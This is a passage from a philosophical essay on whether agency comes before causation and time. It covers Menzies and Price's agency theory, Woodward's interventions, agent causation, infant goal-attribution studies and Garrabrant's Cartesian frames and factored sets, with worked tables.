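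Fields later co-wrote *Conscious agent networks* (Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), which explores a world made entirely of agents and develops a formalism that Hoffman and Prakash published in 2014. The psychology of perception motivates this formalism. Hoffman argues that evolution favours organisms that perceive what is useful over those that perceive what is true, and he compares the objects we see to icons on a computer screen. If he is right, a theory of perception can't start by assuming that the world contains the objects we seem to perceive. Hoffman and Prakash start with agents that are aware of their environments and act on that awareness, without assuming anything about what those environments are like.

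A conscious agent consists of three sets, three rules and a counter. W is the set of possible states of the world, X the set of the agent's possible experiences and G the set of its possible actions. The rules are Markov kernels, which assign probabilities to what comes next:

- P, for perceiving, gives the probability of each new experience, given the state of the world and the previous experience.
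- D, for deciding, gives the probability of each new action, given the current experience and the previous action.
- A, for acting, gives the probability of each new state of the world, given the action and the previous state.

The counter t goes up by one each time the agent decides. If the sets are finite, a kernel is a table of probabilities in which each row adds up to 1.

Fields and colleagues treat awareness as fundamental and irreducible, but they also compare the formalism to Alan Turing's model of computation, which describes what a computer does without specifying what it is made of. A system can satisfy the formalism without being conscious. A look-up table is a kernel in which every probability is 0 or 1, so the program that QBists exclude would qualify, as would a thermostat. The claims that these structures are conscious and that the world is made of them come from the interpretation,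 not the mathematics.

The world W can itself be an agent. Suppose Ann and Bob are two conscious agents and each is the other's whole world. Ann's actions then determine what Bob experiences, and his actions determine what she experiences. Two separate agents would have six kernels, but here the rule by which Ann acts is also the rule by which Bob perceives, and vice versa. So four kernels remain, one for deciding in each agent and one in each direction between them.

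Suppose each agent has only two experiences and two actions, labelled 0 and 1. Ann always does what she has just experienced, and Bob always does the opposite of what he has just experienced. If Ann starts with the experience 0, they continue as follows:

| Round | Ann experiences | Ann does | Bob experiences | Bob does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

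The world here consists only of Ann and Bob. Hoffman and Prakash propose that all of reality is like this, with many more agents, a view they call conscious realism. Fields and colleagues show that larger networks can remember, pay attention and plan, without any assumption about what else exists. But each agent still has an environment. Without Bob, Ann would have nothing to perceive or act on. The network therefore needs no world of non-agents, but it doesn't show that a single agent could exist alone.

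Whether the counter is time depends on what "time" means. Fields and colleagues call it the agent's "proper time", a term from relativity for the time a clock measures along its own path. The counter has an order and a direction but no duration, because a tick can be any length. They can give a tick a minimum length only by adding physics. They estimate a minimum of about 100 femtoseconds, or a tenth of a trillionth of a second, for an agent at body temperature that irreversibly processes one bit. Each agent has its own counter and need not be aware of time at all.

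The kernels, not the counter t, put the events in order. Each kernel takes an earlier value and gives a later one, so the table could still be read from top to bottom if t were deleted. Without this order, Ann's and Bob's rules would contradict each other, like those of the copying agent and the contrary environment in Hutter's loop. Hoffman may be right that the space and time we perceive are part of the screen and its icons, but his agents still need a before and after.

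The kernels between the agents are channels. Bob's experience depends on what Ann does, so it carries information about her. If every row of that kernel's table were the same, his experience would carry no information about her. The definition allows this, so a conscious agent, like Hutter's agent, must formally have an input and an output but need not receive or send any information.

### A first principle for psychology

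The psychologist Michael Tomasello makes a more modest proposal. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he treats agency as psychology's first principle, in the sense that he explains other mental abilities, such as perception, attention and learning, as parts of how an animal pursues its goals. He models an agent as a feedback system that compares its situation with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, so he does not leave agency undefined. He also explains how this organization evolved, from simple goal-directed behaviour in early vertebrates to the shared norms of humans, rather than regarding agency as a basic ingredient of reality. Agency can therefore be psychology's starting point and still have a biological explanation. His model requires an environment, information about it and time to respond, much as the textbook definition does.

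## The view that agency comes before causation

Tomasello uses agency to explain other mental abilities. Menzies and Price go much further and use it to explain causation, on which almost every science relies. If they are right, anyone who defines agents in terms of causes has put the two concepts in the wrong order. Other philosophers don't explain causation through agency, but hold that the person, rather than any event in the person, causes a free action.

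### Causes as means to ends

In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Menzies and Price hold that an event A causes a distinct event B if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. On this view, watering a plant causes it to grow because someone who wanted it to grow could achieve this by watering it. Their title alludes to a traditional theory of colour, which says that a tomato is red if it looks red to a normal person in good light. The redness belongs to the tomato, but nobody can say what redness is without mentioning people who see. Menzies and Price think that causation similarly holds between events in the world, but that nobody can say what it is without mentioning agents.

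They need to explain "effective means" without using the word "cause", and for this they turn to probability. Ordinary probability is not enough, as the example of a barometer shows. Suppose that over 100 days the air pressure is low on 20 and normal on 80, and that the barometer is always accurate:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure low, needle low | 16 days | 4 days |
| Pressure normal, needle normal | 4 days | 76 days |

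A storm follows 80% of low barometer readings (16 out of 20) but only 5% of normal ones (4 out of 80). Storms are therefore much more probable after low readings, but the readings do not cause them, since low pressure causes both.

Menzies and Price replace ordinary probability with what they call agent probability. The agent probability of B given A is the probability that B would happen if an agent brought about A by a free act, which she treats as having no earlier history. Suppose someone opens the barometer's case and sets the needle to "low" by hand. Her act has no connection with the pressure, which is still low on one day in five, so the chance of a storm is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. The chance is the same if she sets the needle to "normal", so setting it low is not a means of producing a storm. If she could lower the pressure itself, she would raise the chance from 5% to 80%, so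 low pressure counts as a cause.

What the agent already knows may change these figures but not the conclusion. If she saw the needle at "normal" before touching it, the chance of a storm is 5% whichever way she turns it.

Agent probability also distinguishes causes from effects. An accurate low reading on a barometer makes it certain that the pressure is low, but setting the needle low leaves the chance of low pressure at 20%. Pumping some of the air out of a sealed chamber containing the barometer, however, would make the needle fall. The difference depends on treating an act as having consequences but no history, and some philosophers trace this asymmetry to the growth of entropy.

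### Circularity and earthquakes

An obvious objection is that the definition is circular. Bringing about a low reading means causing the needle to point to "low", so Menzies and Price seem to explain causation in terms of causation.

They reply that people learn what it is to bring something about from direct experience, not from a definition. A child pushes a cup and it falls, or pulls a blanket and a toy comes closer. Such experiences can teach the child what it is to achieve one thing by doing another, much as someone can learn the word "red" by looking at red things. If so, the child doesn't need to have a concept of causation first, and the definition can start from what the child has learned.

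The reply depends on how much people experience when they act. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that nobody perceives a power by which the will moves the body. A man whose arm is suddenly paralysed tries to move it as confidently as anyone else, and only then finds that he can't. Hume concluded that we learn what our wills can do by observing what regularly follows an act of will. Menzies and Price can accept some of this, because they need only the experience of trying something and getting a result. But an experience of one thing regularly following another is not obviously an experience of agency.

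Even if the reply works, Menzies and Price would have shown only that causation can be defined in terms of agency, not that agents could exist in a world without causes. People might learn what it is to bring something about before they have any other causal concept, even though every instance of bringing something about consists of causes and effects in nerves and muscles.

Another objection is that some causes cannot be manipulated. Menzies and Price consider the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, which resulted from friction between continental plates that nobody could have produced as a means of shaking the city. They answer that an agent can use one event to bring about another because of intrinsic features of the situation, which they take to be non-causal. A situation with similar features also contains a cause and an effect, even if nobody can manipulate it. For example, a geologist might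 compare the plates with blocks that an experimenter pushes together until they slip.

The colour analogy makes this answer more plausible. A stone buried on a planet no one will ever visit can still be red, because it is like the stones that look red to us. In the same way, there could have been causes before there were any agents, including the causes that led to agents.

James Woodward, a philosopher of science with his own theory of causation, objects that the answer relies on the wrong sort of resemblance. Small models of natural phenomena often look right but behave differently from the originals, because forces that hardly matter in a laboratory can dominate over hundreds of kilometres. The blocks are a good model of the plates only if they slip for the same reasons, which appears to mean because of the same kinds of cause. Menzies and Price would have to specify the relevant features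 without mentioning causes, and their general remark that such features exist does not show how.

### Interventions without agents

Woodward's theory also treats causes as ways of changing their effects, but it doesn't require an agent to make the change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, he argues that free action is an inadequate basis for such a theory and replaces it with the notion of an intervention.

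A change to the barometer example shows the trouble with free action. Suppose the owner's joints ache whenever the pressure is low, and that she sets the needle to "low" on those days and no others. Nobody forces her to, so the act seems free in the ordinary sense. But a storm now follows 80% of the times she sets the needle, so setting it looks like an effective way to produce storms. Menzies and Price would answer that she is supposed to treat her act as having no history, which rules out the influence of her aching joints. That gives the right result, but it does so by removing the connection between the needle's setting and the pressure. A spring that came loose at random and knocked the needle to "low" would also lack that connection, so it would give the same result without an agent.

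Woodward's definition of an intervention states this requirement directly. Roughly, a process intervenes on the needle, for the purpose of testing whether the needle affects storms, if it meets four conditions:

- It causes the needle's position.
- It overrides whatever normally moves the needle, so that the position no longer depends on the pressure.
- It has no effect on storms except, possibly, through the needle.
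- It is statistically independent of other causes of storms that do not work through the needle.

On Woodward's account, the needle causes storms if some possible intervention on it would change whether a storm occurs or how likely one is. A random spring meets all four conditions for an intervention. The gloomy owner fails the last condition because her aches depend on the pressure. An intervention need not be something a person could carry out, so the account applies to earthquakes without special treatment. Woodward still has to decide in what sense an intervention is "possible" when no physical process could perform it, which may be the case when we ask whether the moon's position affects the tides.

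The definition uses the word "causes" several times, and Woodward accepts that it doesn't reduce causation to anything else. It isn't tightly circular, because testing whether the needle causes storms requires knowing about other causal relations, such as the one between the spring and the needle, but not already knowing whether the needle causes storms. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, traditional theories took agency or manipulation as a primitive so that they could reduce causation to it. Woodward drops both the agent and the attempt at reduction.

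Price replies that the two accounts are closer than Woodward believes. He grants that his and Menzies's version lacked some elements that Woodward rightly stresses, but maintains that its "subjectivity", the dependence of causal concepts on the standpoint of agents, survives. One way to defend this is to imagine an intelligent creature that can observe everything but never act. It could record that storms follow low barometer readings on 80% of ordinary days and on 20% of days when the spring comes loose. But it would have little reason to regard the second figure as more important, since the first is usually more useful for predicting storms. Only someone who might move the needle needs to know what would happen if it moved independently of the weather.

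This explains well why agents care about causes, but it doesn't show that causes depend on agents. Doctors study poisons because people can die of them, but a poison's chemistry would be the same if nobody cared. The motionless creature could also come to understand interventions out of curiosity. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) makes a related objection to Price's theory, even when it is read only as an account of the rules people implicitly follow when they call something a cause. The paper accepts that agency is related to our concept of causation, but argues that this relation can't account for all the conditions under which people use causal language.

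### The agent as a cause

Theories of agent causation give agency a different kind of priority. Roderick Chisholm, in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964), uses Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff, which moves a stone. The hand moves because muscles contract, and the muscles contract because of activity in the brain. Chisholm thinks that when the man acts freely, the first event in this chain is caused by the man himself rather than by another event, such as the onset of a desire. Timothy O'Connor, in *Persons and Causes* (2000), similarly holds that an agent directly causes the intention that triggers her action.

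This view is meant to explain how an action can be up to the person who does it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, whether an action happens seems not to be up to the agent if earlier events cause it, and seems to be luck if those events leave it open. Another version of the entry describes a less radical idea, that an agent controls her actions by causing events, but her causing them consists entirely of her mental states and events causing them. Chisholm and O'Connor deny that control consists only of such causation.

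C. D. Broad reached the same doctrine in a lecture, *Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism* (1934), by asking when we can say that someone ought to have acted differently. A man who is bound and gagged can't warn his friend however hard he tries, so it is false that he ought to have warned him. But for "ought" to apply, it is not enough that a person would have acted differently if he had willed it strongly. At every stage of addiction, a morphine addict would refuse the drug if he willed it strongly and persistently enough. By the last stage he can no longer will it that strongly, and we stop saying that he ought to refuse. Perhaps he could have if he had chosen differently years before, but then we have to ask whether he could have made those earlier choices, and the same problem arises.

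Broad concludes that moral judgments of this kind require a sense of "could" that does not mean "would have, if". But if nothing before the choice determined how strong the addict's desires were, and his wish to refuse happened to be the stronger, then his refusal was a lucky accident. The addict may reply that he made an effort to support that wish, but unless something determined the effort, it also just happened to occur. Broad thinks that believers in free will therefore want the effort to be completely determined, but by the person as a lasting thing and not by any event or disposition in the person. He calls this "non-occurrent causation" and considers it impossible.

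### Broad's objection about timing

Broad objects that an effort begins at a particular time, so whatever determines it must include something with a date. He argues that this must be an event, because lasting things do not have dates. If a woman sits in a chair from two o'clock and stands up at three, her mere existence does not explain why she stood up at three rather than at half past two, because she was there for the whole hour. A clock striking or her remembering an appointment would explain it, and both are events.

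People often name things as causes, as when they say that a stone broke a window. Broad regards this as shorthand for saying that an event, the moving stone hitting the window, caused the glass to begin to break at a certain moment. He gives a similar account of saying that the moral law determined what someone did. The law is timeless and does nothing, but a person's belief that the law requires an action can begin at a particular time and help to cause the action.

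One reply is that agents exist in time. A woman who stands up at three o'clock exists at that time and exercises her power to stand up then. This is true, but it hardly answers Broad, who wants to know why she exercised it then. If her exercise of the power is a further event, it needs a cause of its own. If it is just her causing the intention to stand up, it has a date only because the intention has one, and the timing of the intention is still unexplained.

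A better answer appeals to the agent's reasons. O'Connor thinks that these influence how likely she is to use her power in one way or another, although she is still the one who uses it. Randolph Clarke proposes that the agent and certain events, such as her acquiring a reason, together cause the action. The woman remembers her appointment at three, which explains the timing, while her own contribution is supposed to make the action hers. Clarke's proposal satisfies Broad's demand for an event in the total cause. But if she could have had exactly the same memory and stayed in her chair, the memory does not fully explain why she stood up, and it is unclear what her own contribution adds.

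Someone could also question whether the timing needs a complete explanation. When a radioactive atom decays at three o'clock, standard quantum theory gives no reason why it did not decay at half past two, yet we still explain the decay by the instability of its nucleus. Broad allows that some events may not be completely determined. His argument is against people who say the agent completely determines the effort, so they can escape it by dropping "completely". But they then have to explain why the effort is more than an accident, which was the problem agent causation was meant to solve. Broad admits he could not refute someone who held people responsible for accidents of this special kind, though he thinks that person would be mistaken.

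A more radical reply is that Broad has the shorthand backwards, and that causes in general are things rather than events. "The stone broke the window" would then be the basic statement, and talk of the stone's contact with the window would describe how and when the stone did it. According to Robert Pasnau, philosophers traditionally took causes to be lasting things, such as substances and their powers, and the preference for events is modern. A few philosophers still defend the older view. If stones are causes in the same sense as people, agent causation is less mysterious but also less special, because the theory starts from things with powers, and agents are only one kind of them.

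Broad's argument is strong against the doctrine he describes, on which a thing that undergoes no relevant change completely determines when an event happens. It is much weaker against Clarke, whose account includes such changes. Even if the doctrine were true, it would not put agency before causation, because it uses "cause" to say what agents do. At most, it would make agents a basic kind of cause. The replies that help to explain timing also place the agent in time, where she can acquire reasons and act on them, so they cannot be used for a timeless God.

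### Infants and goals

Menzies and Price's answer to the charge of circularity assumes that people can understand bringing something about before they understand causation in general. Research on infants is relevant to this assumption. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested whether one-year-olds expect a moving shape to pursue its goal sensibly. The "intentional stance" is Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

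The experiment used a habituation procedure, in which infants watch a scene repeatedly until they lose interest and then see a changed one. If infants look longer at one change than at another, researchers take this as a sign that it surprised them. *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (Premack and Premack, 1997) gives a simplified description of the experiment. One group of infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier and touch a large circle. A control group saw the small circle make the same jump with no barrier. Both groups then saw two scenes without a barrier. In one, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

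The infants who had seen the barrier looked longer at the jump than at the straight path. They already knew the jump, so if novelty had held their attention, they would have looked longer at the straight path. The control group looked equally long at both, which suggests that jumps are not simply more interesting to watch. The infants who had seen the barrier seem to have expected the small circle to take a direct route once nothing blocked it.

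In one test in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), 24 infants aged 12 months saw a character approach an object either directly or by an unnecessary detour. They looked at the detour for an average of 17.3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 16.5 seconds, so individual infants differed greatly. The Bayes factor was about 324, so the results were about 324 times as probable if infants look longer at detours as under the competing hypothesis. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) credit Gergely, Csibra and their collaborators with first showing that infants are sensitive to efficiency, in similar tests on infants between 6 and 12 months old.

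Researchers agree less about what the infants understand. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants evaluate whether an agent's action is rational. Premack and Premack think the experiment shows only that infants attribute a goal. They see taking the shortest path as evidence of motor competence, the ability to adjust one's movements to changed conditions, which they think requires no beliefs. They also object that if infants could attribute goals only to rational things, infants could never regard anything as pursuing a goal irrationally. They admit they can't predict which paths will lead an infant to see a goal, for example whether an infant would see one if a circle somersaulted over the barrier.

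*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a later paper from the group behind the original experiment, adopts a position closer to the Premacks'. It contrasts two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" also mentions a mental state. The paper argues that infants begin with explanations that mention only goals and later extend them to include mental states. It also reports evidence that nine-month-old infants interpret actions in terms of goals.

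On any of these readings, children can recognize goal-directed behaviour before they can talk about it, and they don't seem to need a concept of belief first. The concept of a goal is therefore plausibly psychologically basic, meaning that children do not build it from more sophisticated ideas about minds. This gives Menzies and Price limited support, because their argument concerns what people learn from their own actions, whereas these infants were watching something else move. The infants also needed some grasp of what barriers do in order to expect a different path once the barrier had gone, and that may already be an understanding of causes.

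The experiment cannot establish anything about the nature of agency. The infants responded to the small circle as if it had a goal, but it was an animation and had none. Even if people have an early, even innate, tendency to see agents, agents could still consist entirely of causal processes, just as our tendency to see faces in clouds is no evidence of what faces are made of.

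## The view that choice comes first and time is derived from it

Menzies and Price explain causation through agency, but their agents still live in an ordinary world with a before and an after. Scott Garrabrant tries to assume less. His theory of Cartesian frames starts with an agent that has options, and the outcome of each option depends on the environment. He then tries to derive time from the pattern of outcomes.

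Garrabrant came to the problem through research on AI safety. He was dissatisfied with models like Hutter's, in which an agent and an environment exchange signals through a fixed input and a fixed output. Real agents are parts of the world they act on, and it is often unclear what their outputs are. When someone speaks, the output could be the movements of her mouth or the words. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), he tries to make inputs, outputs and time "derived rather than basic", so that less depends on exactly where one draws the line between agent and environment.

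### A table of options

A Cartesian frame has four parts:

- W is a set of possible worlds, each of them a complete history.
- A is the set of the agent's options.
- E is the set of possible environments.
- A function takes one option a and one environment e and gives one world, written a · e.

When the sets are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. The definition doesn't require the agent to receive inputs, send outputs or persist over time. A single row can represent a momentary act or pushing a button every day for five years.

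Cartesian frames were already known to mathematicians as Chu spaces, and they resemble the tables of acts and states that Leonard Savage used in decision theory. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a version of the theory for philosophers, describes an agent's free choice from a set of actions as the theory's "most fundamental building block". The theory covers what an agent could do but not what it should do, because it doesn't include preferences.

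Garrabrant's main example is a person who either carries an umbrella or doesn't, on a day that is either rainy or sunny. If the person has to decide without knowing the weather, the frame has two rows:

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Don't carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

If the person can see the weather first, there are two more:

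| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it's sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The second table has no column or row for the act of looking, and the only sign that the person can see is that the last two rows exist.

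### Control and observation

Garrabrant replaces outputs with what an agent can control. A property, such as "it is raining", is a set of worlds. An agent can ensure a property if some row of the table lies entirely inside the set, because choosing that row guarantees the property whatever the environment does. It can prevent the property if some row lies entirely outside the set. It controls the property if it can do both. In the first table, the person controls whether she has an umbrella. In the second table, she also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather, since "carry only if it rains" guarantees a match and "carry only if it's sunny" guarantees a mismatch.

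An agent's inputs are defined as what it can observe. Someone who can observe whether it rains can take any two of her options and follow one if it rains and the other if it doesn't. Garrabrant uses this ability to define observability. A property of the world is observable if, for every pair of options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option a such that, in every environment, a₀ leads to the same world as a if that world has the property, and a₁ leads to the same world as a if it doesn't.

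Rain passes this test in the second table. To follow "always carry" in rain and "never carry" in sun, the person can choose "carry only if it rains", and every other pair also has a suitable row. In the first table, no row combines "carry" in rain with "don't carry" in sun, so the person can't observe the rain. She can observe only trivial properties there, meaning those that hold in every world or in none.

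The theory doesn't determine whether the basic options are "carry" and "don't carry" or "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather". The first pair may seem to be the real options, with the conditional rows as policies built from them. But if the second pair is basic, "always carry" is the complicated policy of matching in rain and mismatching in sun. Rain is observable on either reading.

### Why nothing is both

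As long as there is at least one environment, no property is both controllable and observable. In the slides for a talk, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant derives this from a fact about the columns of the table, which he proves in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. The whole argument needs only the two definitions:

1. Take an observable property and suppose that some column contains both a world that has it and a world that lacks it. Let x be an option that leads to the world without the property, and y an option that leads to the world with it.
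2. Since the property is observable, some option does what x does if the property holds and what y does if it doesn't.
3. In this column, that option leads either to a world with the property or to one without it. If the world has the property, it must be the world that x leads to, which lacks it. If the world lacks the property, it must be the world that y leads to, which has it. Both are impossible.
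4. So in every column, either all the worlds have the property or none do.
5. If the property were also controllable, one row would lie entirely inside it and another entirely outside. Those two rows cross every column, so every column would contain worlds of both kinds, which step 4 rules out.

In the umbrella example, a person who observed what she controls would have to follow the rule "carry no umbrella if you are carrying one, and carry one if you aren't".

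Garrabrant takes the result to suggest "a sort of arrow of time", in which the facts an agent can observe come before the facts it controls. The second umbrella table does have an asymmetry, since some options make the umbrella depend on the rain but none makes the rain depend on the umbrella.

However, a fact can be observable in this sense without anyone learning it. Garrabrant adds a third environment to the umbrella table, in which a meteor hits the earth before the person is born. If the meteor strikes, all her options lead to the same world, so she trivially has every policy that depends on it. By his definition, she can therefore observe the meteor. "Observable" means that the agent's options can vary with a fact, which is weaker than information about the fact having reached the agent earlier.

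### Three digits

The umbrella tables contain a single choice. Garrabrant's *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020) covers agents that choose more than once. In its example, two players, Yosef and Zoe, produce a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third, and each sees the digits already chosen. The worlds are the eight possible numbers.

Zoe has four policies, which are the columns of Yosef's frame. She can choose 0, choose 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Yosef has eight options, because he chooses one of two first digits and one of four ways for the third digit to depend on the second:

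| Yosef's first digit, then third digit | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy the second | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then reverse the second | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy the second | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
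| 1, then reverse the second | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef sees the second digit before he chooses the third, yet the second digit isn't observable in this frame. In the column where Zoe copies, the second digit is 0 in the top four rows and 1 in the bottom four, and step 4 of the proof showed that an observable property can't vary within a column. The second digit varies there because Yosef influences it through the first. He can use the second digit to decide the third but not the first, and the definition misses this difference because it treats all his choices as one.

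Garrabrant solves this by moving the choice of the first digit out of the agent and into the environment. The new environments are the four possible values of the first two digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Yosef now has 16 options, one for each way of making the third digit depend on the first two. For example, he can choose 1 if the first two digits match and 0 otherwise, which gives 001, 010, 100 and 111. Any two of the 16 options can be combined into an option that follows one of them when the second digit is 0 and the other when it is 1. The second digit is therefore observable, and Garrabrant calls it observable "after" the first digit.

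Yosef has more options after losing control of the first digit because Garrabrant and colleagues treat options with identical rows as the same act. A complete policy for the original game would specify the first digit and a third digit for each possible pair of first and second digits, which makes 2 × 16 = 32 policies. These produce only eight different rows, because if Yosef chooses 0, his plan for what to do after choosing 1 has no effect, and vice versa. When the environment determines the first digit, Yosef has to be ready for both values, so his plans for both can affect the outcome.

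### Time as finer and finer distinctions

Garrabrant represents a moment in time as a partition of the worlds into groups that don't overlap. Two worlds belong to the same group if their histories agree up to that moment. Before anyone chooses a digit, all eight numbers are in one group. After the first digit there are two groups of four, after the second there are four groups of two, and after the third each number is in its own group. Each partition subdivides the groups of the one before. Garrabrant prefers this picture, in which the passage of time distinguishes worlds from one another, to the more familiar one in which time eliminates worlds one after another.

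He proves that as the partitions become finer, an agent never gains control of a property and never loses the ability to observe one. Time then resembles "a sort of ritual in which control of the world is sacrificed" in exchange for the ability to let one's choices depend on the world. The digit game has 256 properties, one for each set of the eight numbers, so we can count them:

| What is already settled | Properties Yosef controls | Properties he can observe |
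|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162 | 2 |
| The first digit | 16 | 16 |
| All three digits | 0 | 256 |

At the start he can observe only the two trivial properties. After the first digit he can observe anything about the first two digits, but he controls only properties that always depend on the third.

### Is time derived or supplied?

The theorem about control and observation holds for every nested sequence of partitions, even those unrelated to the order of play. Suppose we treat the third digit as settled before the other two. Some ways of settling it determine Yosef's entire policy, so he now controls nothing, and he can observe four properties instead of two. Once all the digits are settled, he still controls nothing and can observe all 256 properties. Control shrinks and observation grows as before, even though the sequence runs in the wrong order, so this pattern doesn't identify which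 sequence is time. In this part of the theory, the modeller supplies the sequence that represents time rather than deriving it from the frame.

In his suggestions for future work, Garrabrant writes that he has "only really touched the surface" of time, and that the version he presents is his favourite for now but he is uncertain about it. He also outlines an alternative that would come closer to deriving time from choice. It would list every pair of partitions where some part of the agent could choose between the groups of one while observing the groups of the other. He thinks the limit of what an agent can choose given what it observes "looks a lot like time".

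The digit game suggests that time could be derived from choice, at least in part. A part of Yosef can choose the third digit while observing the second, but no part of him can choose the first while observing the second, because if Zoe copies, the second digit changes with his choice. Someone given only the table could infer from these facts that the first digit does not come after the second.

But the table contains this information only because its maker knew the rules of the game. Suppose Yosef could also make the first digit copy the second. If Zoe chose to make the second digit the opposite of the first, the two digits would have to be both equal and different. No number would fit in that cell, and the definition of a frame requires a world in every cell. Hutter avoids the same contradiction by ordering the signals. In a Cartesian frame, the modeller avoids it by leaving out Yosef's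 extra option, and the obvious reason for leaving it out is that Yosef chooses before Zoe.

Garrabrant's theory may still show that "before" can be defined without any word for time, which would refute the claim that agency presupposes time by definition. But it would not show that what agents can choose explains why time exists. A geologist can infer the ages of rock layers from their positions, but the layers are in those positions because of when they formed. To explain time by choice, Garrabrant would have to treat Yosef's lack of the missing option as a basic fact, and say that his choosing first consists only of lacking that option. That position is coherent, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer it to the usual explanation, in which Yosef lacks the option because he chooses first.

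What comes "before" what in a frame also depends on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose that on Monday the person with the umbrella writes instructions telling an assistant whether to bring it to her on Friday. She can write "bring it", "don't bring it", "bring it only if it rains" or "bring it only if it's sunny". If the worlds include only Friday's weather and whether she has an umbrella, the frame is identical to the second umbrella table, and Friday's rain is observable even though she made her choice on Monday. If the worlds also include what she wrote, the rain is no longer observable, because "bring it" and "bring it only if it rains" now lead to different worlds even when it rains. Garrabrant accepts that observability varies with the level of description, and one of his aims was to be able to change levels.

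Choice has a weaker place in the mathematics than in the interpretation. Exchanging the rows and columns of any frame produces another frame. In the second umbrella table, this exchange makes the weather the agent, with control over whether it rains, and makes the person's four policies its environments. Nothing in the definition makes one side a chooser and the other its surroundings, just as nothing in the kernels of a conscious agent makes them conscious. Garrabrant imagines the world as an enormous static object and hopes to treat agency as "a special case of the world's structure in general". He does not claim that agents are among the basic ingredients of reality. Choice is a primitive of his theory in roughly the way that "point" is a primitive of Hilbert's geometry.

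### An order without an agent

Garrabrant soon became dissatisfied with his starting point. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he explains that the function from options and environments to worlds "was itself derived, but not treated that way". A frame assumes that the option and the environment can each be changed while the other stays fixed. He wanted to know what this independence consists of, and the answer became a second theory, with no agent in it.

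Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, starts with a finite set of possibilities and the questions one can ask about them. Each question divides the possibilities into groups according to the answer. A factorisation is a collection of questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one possibility. For example, "Is it small or large?" and "Is it even or odd?" form a factorisation of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, if 0 and 1 count as small. Three definitions follow:

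- The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers are enough to answer it.
- One question is before another if its history is part of the other's history, and strictly before it if the other's history also contains something more.
- Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.

Two bits, each 0 or 1, are enough to show how this works. There are four possibilities, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and three natural questions. What is the first bit? What is the second bit? Do they match? The last question is equivalent to what logicians call XOR, which is true when exactly one of the bits is 1. The answers to any two of the questions determine the answer to the third, so any two can serve as the factors:

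| Factors | History of the first bit | History of the second bit | History of the match | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit, second bit | first bit | second bit | both factors | Both bits are before the match, and neither bit is before the other |
| First bit, match | first bit | both factors | match | The first bit is before the second |
| Second bit, match | both factors | second bit | match | The second bit is before the first |

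A fourth factorisation has only one factor, the question "Which of the four is it?" All three questions then have the same history, so none is strictly before another. The four possibilities are the same in every factorisation, but the first bit can be before the second, after it or neither. The order comes entirely from the factorisation, which Garrabrant describes to Filan as "a choice of what comes first". Larger sets have many more factorisations, and the eight numbers in the digit game have 1,681.

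### Inferring the order from statistics

Garrabrant argues that data can restrict the modeller's choice of factors. Without that restriction, this theory would supply the order just as the nested partitions did. He proves that two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. So if two questions are independent in a large body of data, it is reasonable to suppose that they share no factor.

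Suppose someone sends a bit over a noisy line. The bit is 1 on 30% of occasions, and the noise reverses it on 20% of occasions, whichever bit it is. An observer who sees many pairs of bits, without knowing which was sent and which received, finds these frequencies:

| | Second bit 0 | Second bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit 0 | 56% | 14% |
| First bit 1 | 6% | 24% |

The bits match 80% of the time whether the first bit is 0 (56 out of 70) or 1 (24 out of 30), so the first bit is independent of whether they match. The second bit isn't, because they match about 90% of the time when it is 0 and about 63% of the time when it is 1.

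From this the observer can infer that the first bit came before the second. The second bit and the match together determine the first bit, so every factor in the first bit's history must be in the history of the second bit or of the match. The first bit and the match are independent, so their histories share no factors. The first bit's history therefore lies entirely within the second bit's, which makes the first bit before the second. The two bits' histories also can't be identical. If they were, the match's history would lie within the first bit's, because the two bits together determine the match. Since those histories share no factors, the match's history would be empty and the match would never vary, but it does vary.

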